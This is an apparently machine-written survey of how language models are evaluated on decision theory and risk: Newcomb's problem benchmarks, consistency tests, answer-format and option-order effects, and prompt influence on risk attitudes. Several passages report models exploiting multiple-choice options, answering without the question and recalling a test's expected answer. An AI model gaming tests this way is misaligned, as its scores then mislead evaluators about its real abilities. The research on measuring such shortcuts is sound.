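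Evidential decision theory ranks an action by the outcome one would expect on learning that one had taken it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes box B alone can expect $990,000 on average, and one that takes both can expect $11,000. Causal decision theory ranks an action by the outcomes it causes. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking box B alone. A test-maker has to side with one theory to score answers to "What would you take?" as right or wrong, but only needs to know the theories to score answers to "What does causal decision theory recommend?"

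*A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) separates capability questions, which have an answer that all experts should accept, from attitude questions, on which experts disagree. The current version, DTBench, has 407 capability questions, each checked by a second expert, and 130 attitude questions, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results, excludes the attitude questions when it calculates accuracy and reports that random guessing would score 40%.

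In 2024, models differed widely in their attitudes, and the more capable ones leaned towards evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that all models lean this way and more capable ones only apply the leaning more accurately. They asked models capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general capability still predicted its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario.

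Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same correlation among recent Claude models. It also reports that both capability and agreement with evidential decision theory rose when the models had more computation for each answer. According to Cooper and colleagues, Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly, so these questions hardly separate the best models any more.

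Better reasoners tend to give the evidential answer, but this doesn't show that it is right, because capable models also share training data and training methods, and either could produce the same trend. Training can change a model's attitude. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The training compared each answer with others from the same model in a way that favoured defecting. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Most of these questions didn't resemble the training games, so the attitude score seems to measure a disposition that carries over from one kind of task to another. This supports the score better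 than consistency within the questionnaire would.

It is less clear what to call the disposition. The dataset scores agreement with only two theories, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often reasoned about a third, functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside the predictor. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 worked out what this theory or a closely related one would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that the functional and evidential answers were the same, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that they differed, and it gave the functional answer in 10. The score for "agreement with evidential decision theory" may therefore measure agreement with a different theory that usually gives the same answers.

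In one of those transcripts, Mythos 5 also treated an attitude question as if it had a correct answer, although the test-makers had not set one. It recognized the scenario, named the 2017 paper that it came from, recalled which answer that paper defends, and noted the "expected answer" before giving it.

Other questions measure more than a model's preference between decision theories. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one in which an assistant notices that a user's training program will push an AI agent towards causal decision theory, and has to decide whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer. But a model could also say "no" because it doesn't think users need warnings about decision theory.

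Changing the prize can separate the theories more clearly than asking for opinions. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which seven models all took box B alone. When the prize in box B fell from $1 million to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, evidential decision theory recommends this switch, because box B alone averages $991 and both boxes average $1,010. Box B alone is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above 99.95%. The post nevertheless treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. Grok 4 calculated almost the same averages and still took box B alone, so its choice fits evidential decision theory less well than DeepSeek's. With one conversation per model, the test is weak evidence about the models, but it shows how easily an observer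 can mark the wrong answer as the principled one.

### Scoring consistency without a key

A tester can also score how well a model's answers fit together, without using an answer key. The economist Isaiah Andrews sets out a general method for this in *Revealed Rationality*. It uses theorems, such as Afriat's theorem about purchases, which prove that answers satisfy certain axioms exactly when some objective would explain them. A model that passes such a test can't fail any other test of the same rationality standard on the same answers.

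One of the three tests Andrews proposes covers probabilities and rests on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60%. A bettor can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 whatever happens, and keeps 20 cents. The test's penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, which is 10 cents here because the stakes total $2. The penalty is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are coherent, and it can be calculated without knowing whether it rained.

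For purchases, Andrews uses Afriat's efficiency index, which has a problem with exact ties in cost. He proves that drawing prices at random removes this problem with probability one if the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income.

His remaining test, from work by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a rain ticket costs 2 points and a dry-weather ticket costs 1, and a model with 100 points buys 34 rain tickets and 32 dry ones. A buyer who isn't risk-seeking would buy more rain tickets than dry ones at these prices only if it thought rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the next round both tickets cost 1 point, and the model spends 60 points on 28 rain tickets and 32 dry ones, which makes sense only if it thinks dry weather is at least as likely as rain. No single belief explains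 both purchases. They still pass Afriat's test, because the first basket would have cost 66 points in the second round, more than the model had.

Andrews ran no experiments and found no sign that anyone had tried the joint test on a language model, so the evidence for the approach comes from other work. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and, by Andrews's account, found widespread violations and aversion to ambiguity. He also cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who found that more consistent models made more accurate forecasts. This is a form of criterion validity, which scores on keyed risk questions have so far lacked.

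Consistency is also harder for current models than the questions about Newcomb's problem that have an answer key. Cooper and colleagues built a second benchmark, ACCoRD, from nearly 14,000 logical constraints on the probabilities and preferences that models report on philosophical and similar topics. One constraint is that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. They score models on the 567 constraints that they checked by hand. The best models remain well short of full consistency, though they answer nearly all of DTBench's capability questions correctly. Being able to say what a theory prescribes evidently doesn't guarantee consistent answers, although ACCoRD doesn't deal with lotteries in particular.

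A tester who drops the answer key still has to choose a theory, and so still takes a side in the argument between Savage and his critics. Afriat's test requires only a stable ranking of baskets, so an agent that makes Allais's choices could pass it. The joint test requires expected utility, so anyone who is averse to ambiguity fails it. Andrews thinks some people would want that aversion in a system that faces real uncertainty, and he points to weaker tests that would allow it.

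A model can also easily get a perfect score on Afriat's test by always spending half its budget on each good. A model that consistently pursues terrible aims would get a perfect score too. Andrews accepts that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour. He also recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since a forecaster and a cautious pensioner need not give the same answers. He further recommends describing the same problem in several ways and counting contradictions between wordings against the model.

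### What would settle each kind of question

When a question states the preferences or the goal, the correct answer is not in dispute. Whether a correct answer shows skill is still uncertain, but researchers can resolve this by changing the numbers, rewording the question and asking for open-ended answers.

Some questions treat only the risk-neutral answer as correct. Telling the model to maximize the average payoff on these questions helps to separate its attitude to risk from faulty arithmetic. Without that instruction, no experiment could make the risk-neutral answer correct, so the tester would do better to report which utility function fits the model's answers than to count errors.

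Dominated options leave little to dispute, and a model that picked one would most likely have misread the question.

Testers should use Nielsen and Rehbeck's design for pairs such as Allais's. The tester would ask a model which axioms it accepts, have it choose between lotteries in separate conversations, and then show it any conflict between the two. If the model reliably changed its choices and kept the axiom, the tester could fairly call the original choices mistakes by the model's own standard. Models often go along with whatever a prompt seems to suggest, so the tester would also need to show them conflicts between their choices and a made-up axiom that nobody should accept. If a model revised its choices just as readily to fit that axiom, it would only be complying with the prompt.

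Data about models can't establish which decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, but they could show which theory a model follows if evidential, causal and functional decision theory gave different answers to more of the questions.

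## Whether the answer format produces the score

Listing the possible answers can change a score even when nobody disputes which answer is correct. Take a question from STEER-ME, the follow-up to STEER on supply and demand. John makes leather wallets and has 3.3 units of capital. If he adds x units for tomorrow, his expected profit, after discounting and the cost of expanding, is

4.03 × (3.3 + x)^0.45 − x²

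The question asks for the x that maximizes this profit and offers 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09. An economist would set the derivative to zero, which gives

x = 0.907 / (3.3 + x)^0.55

Since x is on both sides, the usual approach is to guess a value, calculate the right-hand side and feed the result back in. Starting from 0, this gives 0.47, then 0.437, then 0.439, so the answer is 0.44.

A solver who can see the options doesn't need the derivative. Putting the four values into the profit formula gives 7.10, 7.01, 6.64 and 6.97, and the first is the highest. The options also help a solver who stops too early and gets 0.47, because the closest option is the correct answer, 0.44. A solver who gets 3.74, which is John's total capital, will notice that it isn't an option and can look for the mistake.

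### STEER-ME and its formats

Raman and colleagues divided non-strategic microeconomics into 58 elements. "Non-strategic" means that no single buyer or seller can move the market price. A small farm choosing between wheat and corn, for example, takes prices as given. The elements cover basic mathematics, consumption, production, whole markets, and the effects of measures such as taxes and price ceilings. A program filled in each question's numbers and calculated the answer, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

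The team tested 27 models, from Llama-2 7B to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The detailed results below come from the preprint of February 2025. The abstract published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives the same numbers of elements and models. Newer models have superseded all 27, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The differences between formats still show how a list of options can help or mislead a model.

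| Format | What the model gets | What the format can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | The question and the options, before it reasons | Performance on an ordinary multiple-choice exam |
| Options hidden | The question alone while it reasons, then the options | Whether its reasoning relied on the options |
| Option replaced | "No other option is correct" in place of one option | Whether it notices that the right answer is missing |
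| Free text | The question alone | Whether it can produce the answer itself |

In the third format, the placeholder replaces the right answer in a quarter of four-option questions and a wrong answer in the rest. A model that always picks the placeholder therefore scores no better than one that guesses at random. In the free-text format, GPT-4o mini extracts the final answer from the model's reasoning. The answer counts as correct if it is within about 2% of the right value and closer to that value than to any other option.

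Raman and colleagues also adjust the probabilities that a model gives to each letter. If a model gives A 3%, B 1% and the other 96% to words that aren't valid answers, rescaling the valid answers to total 100% gives A 75% and B 25%. That makes the model look more certain than it was, so a second version mixes in equal probabilities for all the options. Neither version changes which letter has the highest probability. The adjustment can't detect whether a model is using the options as a shortcut.

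### Plugging in the options

Profit maximization was among the hardest topics. Most models did little better than guessing, although o1-preview did well. GPT-4o got 33.2% of the questions right with the options shown. Raman and colleagues spot-checked correct answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in every case the model had calculated the profit for each option and picked the highest.

Hiding the options during reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score from 33.2% to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. No model that took the free-text version exceeded 10%, but o1-preview didn't take it. Most of the drop from 27.1% to below 10% is the loss of lucky guesses. With four options, a model that knows 2.8% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 27.1%, and one that knows 11% will score about 33.2%. GPT-4o could therefore solve few of these problems even when it could see the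 options.

Replacing the right answer with "No other option is correct" also lowered accuracy, by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o (apparently in percentage points). A model that only plugs in values would choose the best of the three remaining options, even though a better answer exists.

Models also differ in how readily they pick the placeholder, which was the correct answer 25% of the time. Across 20 elements, Claude 3 Haiku picked it in only 5.1% of the cases where it was correct. GPT-4o mini picked it in 74.7% of those cases, but fewer than half of its placeholder picks were right. These figures imply that Claude 3 Haiku picked the placeholder about 2% of the time overall and GPT-4o mini about 41%. The same calculation gives about 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of its fall on profit maximization may reflect reluctance to pick the placeholder.

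Plugging in values works well for comparing four investment plans that someone else has drawn up. It is less useful when a client asks how much to invest, because the client won't supply a list that includes the right answer. A score based on plugging in values is therefore evidence that a model can check proposals, but little evidence that it can find the best plan.

### Options that correct a misreading or cause a mistake

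One STEER-ME question describes 820 urban shoppers who would each buy 5.416 units of bedding at the going price, and 384 suburban shoppers who would each buy 2.528. With the options shown, GPT-4o multiplied each figure by the number of shoppers and got the right total, about 5,412. With the options hidden, it added the two per-shopper figures and got 7.944. When it then saw the list, it chose the closest value, 1,832.01, which was wrong.

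Large numbers in the answer options seem to have prompted models to multiply. On questions of this type, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 38% when the correct answer had five digits and 72% when it had six. Raman and colleagues interpret the large numbers as a cue to add up the whole market. The model doesn't get this cue when a user asks the same question without options.

Options can also lead a model away from a correct answer. On questions about producer surplus (what sellers gain by selling above the lowest price they would accept), GPT-4o did better in free text than when it had to pick a letter after reasoning, so its multiple-choice score understates what it could work out. When it got a question right in free text but picked a wrong option, that option was at least 10% off the right value 78% of the time, so the closeness of the options doesn't fully explain the errors.

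Free text also shows which mistake a model made. A monopoly restricts output, which causes a loss to society called deadweight loss. In these questions, that loss is the area of a triangle. Nearly 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers used the same wrong formula to calculate it. A multiple-choice score would not show this pattern, which someone trying to improve the model would need to know about.

### Shortcuts beyond economics

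Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared formats on 15 benchmarks, including STEER-ME, with another set of 27 models. They measured how much a model gained from the options beyond what lucky guesses would give it. If F is its free-text accuracy, M its accuracy with the options shown and k the number of options, the gain is

E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k]

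The part in brackets is the expected score of a model that answers correctly whenever it could do so in free text and otherwise guesses. A model that scores 60% in free text should score 70% with four options. If it scores 85%, E is 15 percentage points.

Reasoning models generally gained more than others from seeing the options. The team reports that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options shown, without correcting for guessing. This can't be true of OpenAI's o3, which scored 77.34% in free text and so could gain less than 23 points. Strict grading may also have widened the gap on questions with verbal answers, because a program compared the replies with the answer key and could have rejected correct answers that were worded differently. This is less of a problem for numerical answers, such as those in STEER-ME.

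When a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of cases. Making the options harder didn't reliably help either. The team recommends letting a model reason before it sees the options, and reporting its reasoning and selection separately. Delaying the options works less well for reasoning models, which can start reasoning again once the options appear.

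Some models can choose the correct answer without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the grade-school science questions correctly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" from a list that also had a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy no longer worked.

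But Balepur and colleagues don't regard all such success as cheating. In a sample of written reasoning about the science questions, models often guessed at the missing question. Their guess matched the real question 83% of the time when they chose the right answer and 9% of the time when they didn't. Working out a question from its answers takes knowledge, even though it isn't the skill the test-maker meant to measure.

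A choice between lotteries can't be tested this way, because hiding the options would leave the model nothing to reason about. In the $50 item, the only other text is "Which would you choose?" A tester can remove the letters, describe both lotteries in a paragraph and ask for an answer in words, but can't find out what the model would choose if it weren't shown the alternatives.

### Positions and letters

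Every option also has a place in the list and usually a letter, and both can affect the answer. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) found gaps of roughly 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst orders for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. On abstract algebra, GPT-4 got 57% in the original order, 27% in the worst orders and 80% in the best. The worst and best scores are extremes, because the researchers used the answer key to find the most harmful and most helpful order for each question. A random shuffle would change the total score much less.

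They proposed that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right, and that its bias towards certain positions then determines its answer. For example, GPT-4 changed its answer to a question about what most items in shops are even when on sale after the options, which included "overpriced" and "expensive", were reordered. The effect was generally strongest when the model's top two options were first and last, and weakest when they were next to each other.

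Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attribute the bias more to the answer letters than to their positions. Moving every correct answer to position A raised the score of Llama-30B, an early Meta model, from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. To separate the effect of letters from that of positions, they measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied across the four letters. The standard deviation was 5.5 points at first and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B, for instance, could label any position. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice. In some other models, a position effect remained without letters.

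Both teams studied models that are now obsolete, and much of this early work looked only at the probability of the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than first-token probabilities suggest, and that researchers should examine the written answer.

More recent models still show order effects, though usually smaller ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions on a general knowledge benchmark. When models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less affected, but size did not reliably predict the gap in direct answers, which was 8.1 points for DeepSeek-V4 and only 1.6 for the smaller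 DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap also varied with language, and was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese. Extended reasoning nearly removed the effect in the models they tested.

### How often answers change

A small gap in accuracy can hide many changed answers, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often a model changes its answer from where the changing answers land. They rotate the options so that each one appears once under every letter. If the model always picks the same text, its answers fall once on each letter. Only questions where it changes its mind can make the overall totals uneven, so

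unevenness of all answers = share of questions that change × unevenness of the answers to those questions

where unevenness is the standard deviation across letters. Suppose a model changes its answer on 20% of four-option questions, and 40% of its answers to those questions are "A", with 20% on each other letter. Its overall share of "A" is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 40% = 28%. That looks like a slight preference for A, yet a fifth of the questions have no stable answer.

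The researchers also asked three recent OpenAI models the same questions twice in the same order, to see how often answers change by chance.

| Model | Answer changes when asked again | Answer changes when reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering made a clear difference only for GPT-6 Luna. Without the repeat, ordinary randomness in the other two models' answers would have looked like an order effect. The questions were factual and had one-letter replies, so the results don't show that the models are equally steady when they choose between lotteries.

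### When there is no correct answer to fall back on

The best investment for John is 0.44 regardless of the question's format. If a model finds this answer only when it can see the options, it used a shortcut, and its free-text score better measures whether it can solve the problem.

No calculation can show which format produces the right answer to a question of taste. If a model takes the sure $50 when it is listed first and the lottery when that is listed first, there is no more reason to treat one answer as its preference than the other. The same problem arose in Khan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, where the model's ranking of lives disappeared once it could answer "no preference". A format effect on such questions is evidence that the model lacks the preference the tester hoped to measure.

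Combining the two orders doesn't solve this. Ok and colleagues tested a method that multiplies an option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and picks the option with the highest product. Fewer answers changed, but about two in five of those that stopped changing were wrong. Ok and colleagues could identify those mistakes with an answer key, which doesn't exist for questions of taste. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses models to judge pairs of research ideas, separately reports any verdict that reverses with the order, because averaging would hide evidence that the judge couldn't decide.

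### Whether effects near indifference matter

Defenders of preference tests can reply that order decides the answer only when a model has little preference between the options, in which case either answer is acceptable. Ok and colleagues' results with 41 open-weight models support the claim about when order matters. Answers changed mostly when the two leading options had similar probabilities. In a randomly chosen pair of questions, one whose answer changed and one whose answer stayed the same, the first had the smaller probability gap about 85% of the time. The pattern held, though slightly more weakly, when the researchers excluded the answer they had used to measure the gap.

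Whether this makes the effect harmless depends on how the answers are used. Suppose a model chooses between $50 and a chance of $100. It takes the lottery once the chance reaches 45% if the lottery is listed first, but only once it reaches 65% if the lottery is listed second. A user who cares about the average payoff loses at most about $15 in expected value on any one choice, and often nothing.

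The same effect is serious for someone measuring the model's attitude to risk. The first order implies a u($50) of 0.45, which makes the model slightly risk-seeking, and the second implies 0.65, which makes it risk-averse. A tester can't dismiss close choices as unimportant, because they locate the switching point used to estimate the preference. Small losses can also add up if a seller learns that a model favours whatever comes first.

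"Near indifference" also needs a measure that doesn't come from the disputed answers, and money can provide one. If the order of two options determines the model's choice, the tester can add $1, $5 or $20 to one of them and see how much it takes before the model picks it in both orders. An effect that disappears at $1 is trivial for most purposes. In Mazeika and colleagues' example of a choice between a car and money, order determined GPT-4o's answer at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000. Those three sums are too far apart to show whether the range of indifference was narrow or thousands of dollars wide.

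### Comparing formats on the same problems

A convincing test would give current models the same problems in every format, changing the numbers each time so that they can't reuse an answer. For problems with a computable solution, the model would first commit to an answer in free text. A program would then match that answer to the nearest option, so that a reasoning model couldn't solve the problem again after seeing the options. The tester would compare this score with the scores on ordinary multiple choice and on questions whose correct option has been replaced. Grading the working would also help. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) does this for a graduate economics exam taken by 38 models, with separate marks for the final answer, the reasoning and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. If the matched free-text score equals the multiple-choice score and the working is sound, the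 options didn't produce the result.

Lotteries need a different comparison. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) already uses part of it. It labels the two items in each pair with random letters, presents them in both orders and repeats this with several wordings. It still forces a choice, so a tester should add versions with a "no preference" option and versions without letters, in which the model answers in a sentence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that companies rarely reveal the probabilities behind their models' answers, so reordering is the practical remedy for commercial models.

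The tester would also ask each question twice in the same form and, to catch misreading, include some pairs in which one lottery is plainly better. The tester would use the added sums of money to measure how far each format moves the switching point. If a model's switching point stays between 64% and 66% in every version, the format can't explain its caution. If the point ranges from 45% to 65%, the tester can report that range but can't say whether the model is averse to risk.

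## Whether examples and explanations reveal a preference or change it

A model that chooses a sure $50 over a lottery when it must answer with one letter may choose the lottery when it can reason first, or when the prompt opens with a few solved questions. The extra text may have corrected a mistake, like Savage's first response to the Allais problem, or it may have given the model a preference where it had no settled one.

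If a model has a preference that it sometimes fails to act on, different kinds of help should lead it to the same answer, and solved examples that favour caution shouldn't make a risk-seeking model cautious. If the prompt supplies the preference, the model's answers should shift toward whichever preference the examples show. A test can't distinguish these two cases if every solved example agrees with the answer key, as in STEER.

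### STEER's results from 2024

Raman and colleagues placed solved questions on the same subject and at the same difficulty before each test question, a method called few-shot prompting. All the models improved as the number of examples rose to three, including many that had scored below chance without any. GPT-4 Turbo levelled off at three, and every model got worse with four or more. The listed design has runs with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 examples but not 3, so the source of the result for three is unclear. Models received fewer examples when a prompt was too long for them, which may explain it.

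The team also asked models for explanations in two ways. In the "separate" version, a model saw the question and the options and wrote an explanation, and then a second prompt gave it only the options and asked for a choice. In the "together" version, one prompt asked for both. The difference matters because a model writes its reply in order, so an explanation can influence only a choice that comes after it, and the separate version guarantees that the explanation comes first.

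Both versions raised the overall score of every model. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.079 to 0.508 for avoiding the certainty effect and from 0.390 to 0.865 for avoiding the reflection effect. These scores are normalized accuracies. If each question had two options, GPT-4 Turbo went from about 54% to 75% correct on the first and from about 70% to 93% on the second.

GPT-4 Turbo did not necessarily become more consistent. If the key to the certainty question is based on average payoff, an explanation that works out the averages leads to the answer marked correct, while an equally consistent one that favors caution does not. The reflection question tests none of the axioms, so the higher score on it means only that the model agreed with the key more often.

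### What a solved example can teach

A solved example can teach a model the answer format, a method of working, or the rule the test-maker uses to decide which answers are correct. Learning that rule interferes with measuring the model's preferences, though learning the format is harmless. For example, opening a prompt with three lottery questions, each with the higher average payoff marked correct, is nearly the same as instructing the model to choose by average payoff.

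Not every example reveals the answer key. A risk-neutral agent prefers an even chance of $100 to a sure $20, and so does an agent with square-root utility, which values that lottery at $25. If the sure sum is $40, only the risk-neutral agent takes the lottery. A tester can therefore write examples on which the two agents disagree, answer them once as each agent would, and put either set before the $50 item.

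| Examples before the $50 item | What they convey | What a changed answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Geography questions with lettered answers | The format | The model had trouble with the format |
| Lotteries answered for a risk-neutral agent | The format, a method and a key | Nothing definite without the next two rows |
| The same lotteries answered for a square-root agent | The format, a method and the opposite key | The model copies whichever key it sees, if its answers differ from those in the row above |
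| The same lotteries with random answers | The format and the topic | Seeing lotteries is enough to change the choice |

STEER ran only the second of these. Several later studies have used examples or answer keys from agents with other preferences, but none ran everything in the table.

### Examples from agents with other preferences

The closest is by Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, which they updated in 2026 with results for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. They simulated customers who divide a budget between two assets. Only one asset pays out, each with a 50% chance, and their prices vary. The customers differed in ordinary risk aversion and in disappointment aversion, which is extra weight on the worse outcome:

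U = w × u(better) + (1 − w) × u(worse), where w = 1/(2 + β)

When β is 0, both outcomes get equal weight and the customer follows expected utility theory. When β is 0.5, the better outcome gets a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. Each model received 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 of a customer's past choices and then recommended what that customer would like most in 25 new situations.

With no past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximized the expected return. Five past choices from a typical, mildly cautious customer brought its recommendations within 5% of that customer's best choices on average. With only one past choice, it copied the pattern too literally. For some customers, it put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset over a wide range of prices. No attitude to risk justifies that recommendation, because the two assets were equally likely to pay and the same money would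 have bought more of the cheaper one.

However, GPT-5 learned only one of the two traits from the examples. As the history grew, its recommendations for the typical customer approached the right level of ordinary risk aversion, but the estimate of β stayed near zero even after 125 choices. The data contained enough information to learn both traits, since Claude and simple statistical methods did so fairly well. GPT-5 apparently kept returning to expected utility theory or had trouble detecting the second trait.

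Kim and colleagues asked models for recommendations on someone else's behalf, so they did not test the models' own preferences. But their results show that a strong model can infer an unstated answer key from a few answers, which could explain a rise in a few-shot score.

Small models may not be able to infer a pattern of choices from examples. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters up to 40 lottery choices made by an agent with a chosen utility function, and told them to follow the pattern. The models did not get better at predicting the agent's other choices. The best fine-tuning method raised their accuracy to 85–98%, depending on the model and the target. If small models can't infer the pattern from 40 examples, the improvement of STEER's small models with three examples is more likely to come from learning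 the format.

The same small models responded strongly to the prompt's tone. On a 13-question survey for investors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 with an aggressive one and 15.9 with a cautious one. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that mood had a similar effect, and that inducing fear in a model raised the risk aversion estimated from its choices.

A prompt can even change behaviour that an attitude to risk shouldn't affect. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however cautious you are, because your bid decides only whether you win and not what you pay. When the prompt told models that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, the average bid fell from 2.67 below the item's value to 4.71 below it. With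 $6 in place of $4, Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by 8.40 on average. The models seem to have generalised caution or boldness from the prompt to a task where neither should affect the bid. A tester who looked only at lotteries would have concluded that the models' attitude to risk had changed.

### A test where the risk-neutral answer is wrong

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, reversed the usual key. They want AI agents to be risk-averse, since an agent that cares little for huge gains would be cheaper to pay for cooperating with people. Their target agent has the utility function

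u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars. It values an even chance of $100 at about $38. In one of their test questions, the agent has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between these gambles:

- Option a: an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and otherwise a loss of $70,000.
- Option b: a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and otherwise a loss of $70,000.

Option a averages $14,280 and option b averages $678,800. STEER's key would mark b correct, but Dhoot and colleagues' key marks a correct. Their utility function penalizes a $70,000 loss so heavily that the size of the prizes hardly matters, and a has the smaller chance of a loss (14% against 22%).

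All four models tested readily followed the target when the prompt described a risk-averse character. A description therefore supplies a preference at least as well as examples do. The study also compared two kinds of training. One trained the character into the models using open-ended situations with no lists of options, and the other used solved multiple-choice questions.

The comparison helps to distinguish a preference from a habit. When the researchers replaced the list of options with a budget to divide freely, models trained on solved questions often reused the template from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble, because they had learned how to answer only one kind of question. The two Qwen models with character training made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time across the changed formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the other methods. But on the Gemma models,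 the other methods did as well as character training or better. One Gemma model with character training had also learned to be cautious but not to the right degree, since it was too cautious on every question close to the target agent's point of indifference.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

The largest direct comparison of prompts is by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, who tested 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were commercial, seven were open-weight, and six were intermediate versions of open models from different stages of training. All the questions came from three pairs of lotteries:

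| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair appeared as gains and as losses, and in both orders. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others gave a history of 20 or 100 past outcomes from each option. The prompt asked for the choice alone, the choice with one sentence of explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical explanation. That made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times.

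The researchers compared the answers with those of an agent that always maximizes its average payoff. Among the commercial models, the answers of the three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1. Those of the four conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated at less than 0.5. People's answers correlated with the agent's at only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose lotteries on which people tend to depart from the theory. No commercial model's answers closely resembled people's, and the highest correlation with people's answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

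Changing the order of the options barely affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes this difference. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model.

Conversational models were also much more sensitive to whether the amounts were gains or losses, but this result is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. An agent that maximizes average payoff does this, because the option with the larger average gain also has the larger average loss. But in the second pair, a cautious agent could take both the sure gain and the sure loss of 3,500 to avoid risk, and the sure loss is also smaller than the average risky loss.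 These choices are coherent, yet the agent would get the lowest possible consistency score on this pair.

When shown histories of outcomes, every commercial model moved away from payoff maximization, and the conversational models did so dramatically, whereas people moved slightly towards it. Part of the shift may not reflect any change in attitude, because a short history is poor evidence of which option has the higher average payoff. In the first pair, the option with the lower true average will do better in nearly half of all 20-outcome histories. In those cases, a careful reader who goes by the outcomes shown will choose differently from one who knows the probabilities.

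### One sentence of explanation, or some mathematics

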